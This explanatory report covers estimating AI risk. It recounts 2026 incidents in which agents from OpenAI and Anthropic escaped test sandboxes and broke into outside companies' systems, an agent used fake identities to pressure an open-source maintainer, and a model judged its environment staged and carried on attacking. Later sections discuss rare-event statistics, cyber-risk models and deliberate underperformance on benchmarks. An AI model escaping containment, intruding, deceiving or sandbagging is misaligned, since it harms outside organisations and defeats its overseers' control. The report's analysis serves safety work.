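In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Without authorisation, agents running on these models got out of their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intrusion, contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, the two companies attributed it to OpenAI's models.

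According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI described a model that was "hyperfocused" on solving the test it was given. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul* reports, based on an investigation of the attack, that about 700 agents took part and coordinated on a message board they had made.

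The attack was an incident because the agents broke into a company's systems and used stolen credentials. It was also a near miss because the harm was far smaller than it could have been. Two other cases became public within three weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure.

| Case | What went wrong | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | They left a test environment and entered a real company's production systems | Hugging Face detected and contained them |
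| Anthropic's Claude models, from April | They reached the internet from tests that should have been offline, and entered the systems of three organisations | In one case, Claude published a harmful software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 strangers' systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests, disclosed on 4 August | An agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, and used invented identities to put pressure on its maintainer | The maintainer refused the code |

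In the first and last cases, people outside the organisation running the test stopped the agent, so a precursor score would depend on how other targets would have responded. The Institute for Security and Technology calls Hugging Face a unique target, an AI company that uses AI for its defence, and thinks that similar intrusions elsewhere could easily have done more damage. If, for example, Hugging Face would miss such an intrusion one time in 20 and a typical company would miss it one time in two, using Hugging Face's rate would give the event a tenth of the score that the typical company's rate would give. If the agents could equally well have chosen another target, the higher score is the better guide to the next attack.

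The think tank rated all of these events Level 2. The February evidence arguably supported that level already, so the rating would have been the same before and after the attack. A stricter reader could have chosen a higher level. By the think tank's own analysis, the attempt on the open-source project combined unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation, and three indicators in a single case is one sign of Level 4. The think tank may have chosen the lower rating because widespread production incidents are another sign of Level 4, but it isn't clear how many signs a case needs.

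In one run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, and that this was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and carried on. Believing it was in a test made the model more dangerous, whereas developers' usual concern about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. The Observatory's cases include Gemini wrongly treating ordinary conversations as tests, so the same mistake could occur outside a laboratory.

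### What was on record before 11 July

A fair test of the three framings can use only what somebody could have known before the attack. Some earlier events were public by then, some were known only inside a company, and in others nobody seems to have realised what had happened.

| When | What happened | Who knew before 11 July | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to March 2026 | The Observatory's monthly cases rose 4.9-fold | Everyone | April |
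| February | OpenAI first rated a model "High" for cyber ability | Everyone | February |
| April and May | Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack | Everyone | By May |
| From April | Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic identified the cases only in a later review | 30 July |
| Early May | OpenAI's agents collaborated while planning the hack, by OpenAI's later account | Not established | 5 August |
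| June | The Observatory recorded 158 cases, half the daily rate of March | The Observatory | In a report of 28 August |
| Before July | Earlier OpenAI models met the same weakness in the sandbox and gave up | Not established | 20 July |
| Weeks before the attack | OpenAI's staff noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour by its agents | OpenAI's staff | Late August |

The early May date comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of OpenAI's statement. If it is right, the agents had been working together for about two months before the attack. Digital Trends' *A new watchdog is tracking when AI goes rogue* reports that OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks beforehand. Events at Google in May and on an Australian government portal in June also came to light only later.

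Until the attack, the public record showed a growing danger but no escape. On 23 June, 18 days before the attack, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) published *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, for which they interviewed 14 experts. They wrote that their detection methods had not been tested on real loss-of-control incidents because none had been confirmed. They also thought that an agent that escaped and gathered resources by itself would need abilities that current systems had not fully demonstrated, although the gap was closing fast. Claude models had already entered real organisations' systems by then. These cases support the researchers' warning that many of the most informative traces were in companies' private logs.

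#### Capability evidence

Capability evidence published between February and May showed that models had become much better at hacking and that one could complete a simulated attack on a whole network. This evidence passes the first two tests for a leading indicator of a break-in, since it changed months beforehand and an agent can't break into a company without the skill to do so. It did not show which company was at risk, or that the danger would come from a developer's own tests.

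The third test depends on what people had agreed to do at a given score. No OpenAI model had reached "Critical", so the company's rules required strong safeguards only before release. The framework was designed mainly to address misuse of released models by customers, whereas the attack came from agents that OpenAI was running itself. OpenAI had several months to act on the warning, but its threshold did not require the action that would have prevented the attack.

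#### Hazard evidence

The most specific warnings came from the test environments. The Institute for Security and Technology found that all of the summer's events shared three conditions: some of the filters that block dangerous requests were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A developer could check for each condition before a test and record how many of its tests met all three.

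OpenAI said the weakness in the sandbox was not new and that earlier models had given up trying to get past it. In a related case, an OpenAI model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish its work on a public site, despite instructions to post only to an internal channel. A manager might have been reassured that the sandbox had held against the earlier models, but an NRC analyst would have asked how likely it was to hold against a more capable or more persistent one. The weakness stayed the same while the models improved, so analyzing only the sandbox or only the models would have missed how quickly the risk was growing.

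Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access, about one in 23,500. But Claude could reach other organisations only in runs with a live internet connection. If, for example, 600 of the runs had one, the rate among them would be one in 100. A developer needs the rate per connected run to judge the danger of leaving a connection open.

#### Harm evidence

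Counts of harm gave almost no warning. News-based databases include only reported events, and nobody had reported the Claude cases. The Observatory's count did include agents getting around restrictions, and a reader of those cases could have seen that agents would cross a boundary to finish a task. But the number of cases had halved between March and June, so anyone who relied on the trend would have been reassured just before the attack. The number rose in July, but most of that month came after the attack began, so the rise can't count as a warning.

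### What one attack can support

A sign that investigators find after an attack may be common in quiet times too, like the repair backlogs at the hypothetical plants. Its strength as a warning is a ratio:

$$\text{strength of a warning sign} = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{attack follows})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no attack follows})}$$

The attack on Hugging Face shows that the numerator of this fraction isn't zero, but not how large the denominator is. If OpenAI's staff notice odd behaviour by agents in 20 of every 26 weeks, they would probably have noticed some in the weeks before the attack whether or not it was coming. If they notice it in only one week of every 26, seeing it before the attack would have been a good reason to stop the tests. OpenAI could estimate the denominator from its own records by counting the weeks in which staff raised similar concerns and no agent got out.

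Several of the public signs appeared without any known attack of this kind soon afterwards, including OpenAI's "High" rating of a model in February and the March peak in the Observatory's count. These may have been false alarms, or early warnings of events that took longer to happen or that nobody noticed. The discovery of the Claude cases is a reason not to assume that a month with no known events had none. An analyst reviewing April in June would have wrongly recorded that no event followed the warning.

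The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether these events clustered at two companies because their models had crossed a shared capability threshold. That is possible, since models that could complete long attacks had only recently appeared. But both companies' models were also undergoing many hacking tests with some safeguards off, so such events were most likely to be detected in their models. Telling the two explanations apart would require searching other developers' test logs in the same way, including those of developers whose models score lower.

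One case can refute a general claim, though it cannot establish how often a sign predicts an attack. The attack shows that a weak sandbox is not safe just because earlier models failed to get out of it. The Claude cases show that a developer may not know when its agents have entered somebody else's systems, because at least three months passed between the earliest case and its disclosure.

Anthropic published the results of its review nine days after the two companies attributed the attack to OpenAI's models. The logs already existed, so Anthropic could have searched them for unauthorised access in May and might have found the first case then. OpenAI would have learned of it only if Anthropic had told other developers, just as the operators at Three Mile Island needed somebody to tell them about the valve at Davis-Besse. A requirement to search test logs regularly and share near misses would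 therefore have been useful before July, even if nobody could have estimated how likely an attack was.

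## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

Before any agent has escaped a sandbox, a developer who has to judge it has only a record of runs without an escape. That record limits how likely an escape can be in each run, but it doesn't rule one out. If the limit is too loose to be useful, researchers can extrapolate from how close the test runs came to an escape, or break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each.

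### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same chance $p$ of happening in every session, and that the sessions are independent. The chance of $n$ sessions in a row without the event is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any $p$ that would give the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest $p$ that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and the right-hand side is almost exactly −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

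$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. It gives 30% for ten trials, where the exact figure is 26%, but the difference hardly matters beyond about 30 trials.

After a million clean sessions, the upper limit is three events per million sessions. A service that then handles a billion sessions could have up to 3,000 events, though the true rate could be far lower or even zero. To lower the limit to one event per billion sessions, the developer would need three billion clean sessions, which is more than the service would handle.

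In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

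### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Aviation has a much stricter standard. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. By the rule of three, a manufacturer trying to show this through testing alone would have to fly 1,000 aircraft day and night for about 340 years without such a failure.

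Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that someone starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After $n$ hours without a failure, the chance of a further $m$ hours without one is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

If the future period $m$ is as long as the failure-free record $n$, the chance of no failure is one half, so a thousand hours of perfect operation gives only even odds of another thousand. A million failure-free sessions would give about a 0.1% chance that the next billion are failure-free.

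That 0.1% depends heavily on the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that the failure cannot happen. Someone who initially gave that possibility a 50% chance would be almost certain of it after a million clean sessions. The record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting assumptions. Evidence about the design, such as an inability argument, can therefore change the estimate more than the clean record does. But the evidence has to be very strong to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered experience with similar software and mathematical proof, and doubted that either would be strong enough.

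### When a clean record stops being informative

The rule of three applies only while new sessions resemble the old ones. OpenAI's earlier models gave up trying to escape the company's sandbox, but even a million such runs would not have given an upper bound on how often their successors could escape. Attackers who learn from failed attempts also change the conditions. Developers should therefore restart the count when they change the model, its tools or its users, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the probability of the event.

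The sessions also have to be independent. Suppose a million sessions come from 1,000 customers, each of whom repeats one task 1,000 times. If the outcome depends mostly on the task, the developer has effectively observed about 1,000 trials, and the limit is three in 1,000 instead of three in a million.

The probability of an event that can happen only once is even harder to estimate. No one can run repeated trials of humanity permanently losing control of AI, and every estimate made before it happens will rest on a count of zero. Most of the roughly 70 years since the first AI programs are uninformative about the years ahead, because no AI system could then have caused such a disaster. Counting each of the 70 years as a trial without the event would give an upper limit of about 4% a year, but that limit is not a reliable guide to future years.

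### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A test in which a model never misbehaves can still contain information about how likely it is to misbehave. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, shows how developers can use that information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer another. The researchers call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour on one try might have an elicitation probability of one in 100 or one in 100 million, and a developer can measure the difference.

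Developers can estimate the probability of a harmful answer by sending the same query many times. For very small probabilities, they can instead choose a specific harmful answer in advance and calculate how likely the model is to write exactly that text, which takes only one pass through the model.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment includes more extreme queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. It is a rough guide to the riskiest query among $n$. Jones and colleagues assume that, far enough into the tail,

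$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that the developer estimates from the test. This means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the probability by the same proportion. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel.

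Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-8}$, and the single riskiest has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 between the top 1 in 100 queries and the top 1 in 1,000, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Queries | Probability for the riskiest query | Source |
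|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no bad answers. According to the forecast, one of the first 100,000 users could well find a query that produces a bad answer one time in ten.

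#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a model wrote up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted their curve to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with what happened in samples of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten.

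| Measure | Tail method | Simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 queries), in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the tail method's forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Larger tests gave better forecasts. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

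The method did better in a more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. Its estimates for the riskiest query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (0.17 powers of ten). The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. Those questions were artificial, and a model's answers may not match what it does with real tools.

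#### What the forecasts cannot reach

Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source. But real users change their behaviour, and attackers adapt to the model they face, so the rarest real queries may be unlike anything in the test. For example, testing a model on a million cooking questions would not show how it responds to a determined hacker.

The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase, but deployed models handle billions of queries a day. The researchers' view that reaching a billion needs only slightly more extrapolation seems optimistic, because the forecast rests on ten data points and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance. In the invented example, if the exponent shrank by 30% with each tenfold increase instead of by half, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a probability of about 1%, not 10%.

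Evaluators also have to specify the behaviour in advance and recognise it in an answer. This is feasible when a model is asked for a dangerous recipe, but much harder when an agent spends hours on a task and might do harm at any step. Running such a task thousands of times would also be expensive.

Within these limits, the method can supply a leading indicator. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk. This probability rises before anyone receives a harmful answer, so developers can respond by changing the model's filters.

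### Breaking an unprecedented event into steps

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem before there had been any large reactor accidents to count. They divided the accident into smaller failures that had happened often enough to measure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which American regulators published in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The study was the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the failures that could combine to cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault through each safety system that might stop it. Analysts then combine the probabilities of the steps to estimate the probability of the accident.

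Analysts can't list AI's possible failures with the same confidence. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that a general-purpose model's plausible output can also hide its errors.

In their adaptation of the method, Wisakanto and colleagues try to make the list of hazards more systematic. Assessors work through four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if the system is good at it and if it is bad at it. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harm and backwards from the harm to the system, then put the likelihood and severity of each into broad bands instead of using exact probabilities. A spreadsheet tool combines the results in a report card.

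Probability bands show that the exact probability is unknown, but they widen quickly when assessors multiply them. If an estimate has three factors, each uncertain across a tenfold range, the product could be anywhere within a thousandfold range. A range that wide can be enough to show that one risk is much larger than another, but it is rarely enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

### Turning benchmark scores into expected harm

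SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has a more detailed method, which Murray and colleagues set out in six steps:

1. They choose scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their example lists allow 560 combinations, which they cut down by removing unrealistic or rare ones.
2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They divide the chance of success into steps.
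3. They estimate the baseline, which is the risk if attackers had little or no help from AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. They choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that serve as indirect evidence about a factor in the model. At present these are mostly benchmark scores.
5. They ask experts to map scores to factors. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malicious software if a given task were the hardest that its AI model could solve.
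6. They combine the estimates by simulation to get a range of possible annual harm.

For step 5, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The group then discusses the answers with help from skilled forecasters, and everyone estimates again. In this procedure, called a Delphi study, people commit to a view on their own before they can learn from one another.

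The result is a curve for each factor, so the modellers can use a new AI model's score to read off a new probability without asking the experts again.

#### A small worked model

Suppose analysts want to estimate how often criminals will succeed in holding small manufacturers' data to ransom in one country. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Factor | Value | Evidence | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
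| Attempts a year | 100 | Police and insurance records | Harm, as a base rate |
| Attackers get into the network | 0.5 | Score on a hacking benchmark | Capability |
| Monitoring misses them | 0.2 | Simulated break-ins at similar firms | Hazard, as a test of a safeguard |
| Attackers take over the backups | 0.1 | Score on the benchmark's harder tasks | Capability |
| Damage per success | £2 million | Past insurance claims | Harm, as severity |

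The expected number of successful attacks a year is

$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$$

and the expected damage is £2 million. If a new AI model raises the last probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected number rises to three and the damage to £6 million.

Some factors can themselves be calculated from other probabilities. Suppose attackers can get in either by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or through a flaw in the company's website, which also works 30% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.5.

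The model also shows that, to bring the expected number back to one, the monitoring would have to miss only one break-in in 15 instead of one in five. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and criticise capability thresholds because they can't provide this figure. A company that adds safeguards when a score crosses a threshold doesn't know how much they reduce the risk, or whether that is enough.

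#### Carrying the uncertainty through

All five values are uncertain. Suppose that 50 and 200 attempts are equally likely, and that the chance of taking over the backups is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The four combinations give 0.5, 2, 2.5 and 10 successful attacks a year. The average is 3.75, which is higher than three of the four results because the largest result raises it.

A real model has too many combinations to list, so a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts call this a Monte Carlo simulation. Each pass uses the same expert's estimates for every factor, so one expert's view of one factor is not combined with another expert's view of a different factor. The output can support a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds £15 million a year".

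The simulation doesn't automatically capture links between factors. If criminals hear that attacks have become easier and make 200 attempts instead of 100, the three expected successes become six. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

### What the published cyber models found

Murray and colleagues built nine models of attacks, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to elite state hackers spying on governments. They used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them.

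They compared three levels of AI help: the baseline, the best scores available in October 2025, and a model that solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench. The best available models had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. With those models, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest relative increase was for amateur email fraud. With a model that solves every task, estimated harm was significantly higher still.

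In some scenarios, the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

In the other two scenarios, elite espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, the estimated harm fell when attackers had help from current AI. One explanation is that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the baseline's long upper tail and lowered the average.

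Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransom attacks on small companies. For the others, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and prompted it to answer as five different security specialists. Comparing the two groups on the scenario that both assessed gives some idea of the method's uncertainty:

- For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away.
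- For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, their estimates were up to 70% lower.
- Human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times larger.
- The average of the human estimates lay above the middle half of their range, so a few very high estimates had a large influence on it, as in the example with four combinations.

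The two groups agreed on how likely each step was but not on the scale of the problem, and a release decision depends on both. The simulated experts also sometimes rated a model that could solve a harder task as less helpful to attackers than one that could solve only easier tasks. That can't be right, because the first model could solve the easier tasks too.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They present the results as illustrations of what such models could do, but think comparisons between scenarios are already useful.

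### Disagreement among experts

The expert estimates are an obvious reason to doubt these models. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario. At least one lost track and gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

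The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group were less sure of their estimates, as careful estimators might be. On a scale where 1 means uncertainty rises perfectly in step with disagreement, the experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some were confident even though their estimates were far from the group's. They could have been right, because the group's average can be wrong.

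Murray and colleagues reply that experts disagree whether or not anyone writes the disagreement down. Publishing an estimate for each factor lets two experts discover that they disagree only about, say, the number of attackers, and then look for better evidence on that. This is a good argument for publishing the separate estimates, but a weaker one for relying on the overall estimate, which is affected by the disagreements about every factor.

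The modellers also tested whether experts notice bad figures. They gave one reviewer 12 probabilities for a scenario, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons supporting them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one person could spot errors in a field with plenty of past cases.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of data about software flaws and breaches, while no comparable database of biological attacks exists. Experts on biological risk must therefore reason mostly about attacks that have never occurred. Murray and colleagues use the absence of attacks to set an upper limit on the risk. By the rule of three, 30 years without a certain kind of attack would imply a rate of no more than about 10% a year. But that limit comes from a period when would-be attackers had little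 help from AI, so it can support the baseline but not the estimate of how much risk AI adds.

Another approach skips the steps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to spread probabilities over levels of harm for the next five years, using a classification of 24 kinds of risk. A survey like this can cover far more risks than a detailed model, including discrimination and misinformation. However, if two experts give different answers, the numbers don't show which step they disagree about, and there is no intermediate step to test.

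### Saturated benchmarks

A key risk indicator works only while scores can still rise. Once an AI model solves every task, every stronger model gets the same estimate. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how quickly this can happen.

Murray and colleagues deal with this partly by excluding benchmarks on which the best models are already close to the maximum. They also ask experts about abilities that no model has yet, so the curve extends beyond current scores. This is an advantage over uplift studies, which can only test existing models. But the estimates then matter most where the experts have the least evidence. In the ransom scenario, the spread of human estimates widened as the benchmark tasks got harder.

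Replacing a saturated benchmark is slow because experts have to map the new scores to every factor, which can take up to a month of part-time work for one model. If AI abilities double every four months, they can grow by a quarter of a doubling while the modellers update a single scenario. Simulated experts would be faster, which is a large part of their appeal, but the evidence that their quantitative estimates are accurate is still weak.

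A benchmark score may also be too low because the testers didn't get the model's best performance or because the model deliberately underperformed. Such an error would lower every factor that depends on the benchmark, in every scenario. In the worked model, if a low score halved both capability factors, the estimate would be a quarter of what it should be. Murray and colleagues expect that if future risk models include the chance of such an error, it could matter more than any other factor.

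### Scenarios that nobody modelled

The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and the method favours attacks that have been common. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term to a model, a small probability that the outcome occurs by a route the model omits. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity.

They defend this by arguing that truly new kinds of attack probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for a company planning next year's security budget, since most of its losses will come from familiar crimes. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, where an unfamiliar route could account for most of the expected harm.

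The method estimates how much AI multiplies an existing risk, so it is hard to apply to events that have never happened, because any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of attackers and attempts is zero, so experts would have to invent an absolute number for a world with more capable AI. Loss of control has no baseline without AI, because the AI itself is the cause. Tests can still provide the probabilities of later steps, such as whether an agent can leave a sandbox or evade a monitor, but there is no past record for estimating the first factor, how often an agent would try.

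Estimates of safeguards have a similar gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unresolved how to describe the effectiveness of controls with little history of use. Murray and colleagues leave out AI developers' own safeguards and assume that attackers can make full use of the AI model because, they point out, determined people can currently get past the protections on even the best models. They also leave out improvements in companies' defences. Both choices push the estimates up, while the missing scenarios push them down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

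### Whether a number is better than a word

Critics can fairly say that a figure such as £6 million a year looks more certain than the guesses behind it. The modellers answer that estimates given in words are worse because nobody can show them to be wrong. Almost any outcome fits a claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but a model that predicts ten times the damage needs review if the damage hardly changes.

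In the worked example, the chance of a year with no successful attacks is about 5% if the expected number is three a year, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, and 37% if it is one. A single year without a successful attack would therefore be good evidence against an expected number of three.

Experience provides almost no feedback on probability estimates for rare disasters. At a single refinery, for example, ten years without an explosion would barely help distinguish a yearly risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100, although a regulator might accept only the lower risk.

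The steps in a risk estimate can be easier to test than the overall probability. Murray and colleagues plan to predict the results of uplift studies before researchers run them, and to compare predictions with security firms' records. Under one of their models, each attacker should launch noticeably more ransom attacks of a particular kind once AI solves all of BountyBench. Even if attacks did increase, the cause would be hard to establish, because AI models and criminals' methods are both changing quickly.

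The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that experts have reached no consensus on it. Two developers could therefore follow the code in good faith and publish estimates of the same risk that differ tenfold.

Comparing safeguards depends much less on the uncertain figures than estimating total expected harm does. In the worked model, halving the share of break-ins that the monitoring misses halves the expected harm whether criminals make 50 attempts a year or 200. A company can therefore choose between better monitoring and better backups without knowing how many attempts there will be. Deciding whether to release the AI model requires an estimate of the total, and for an event with no precedent, the number of attempts is usually the factor nobody can measure.
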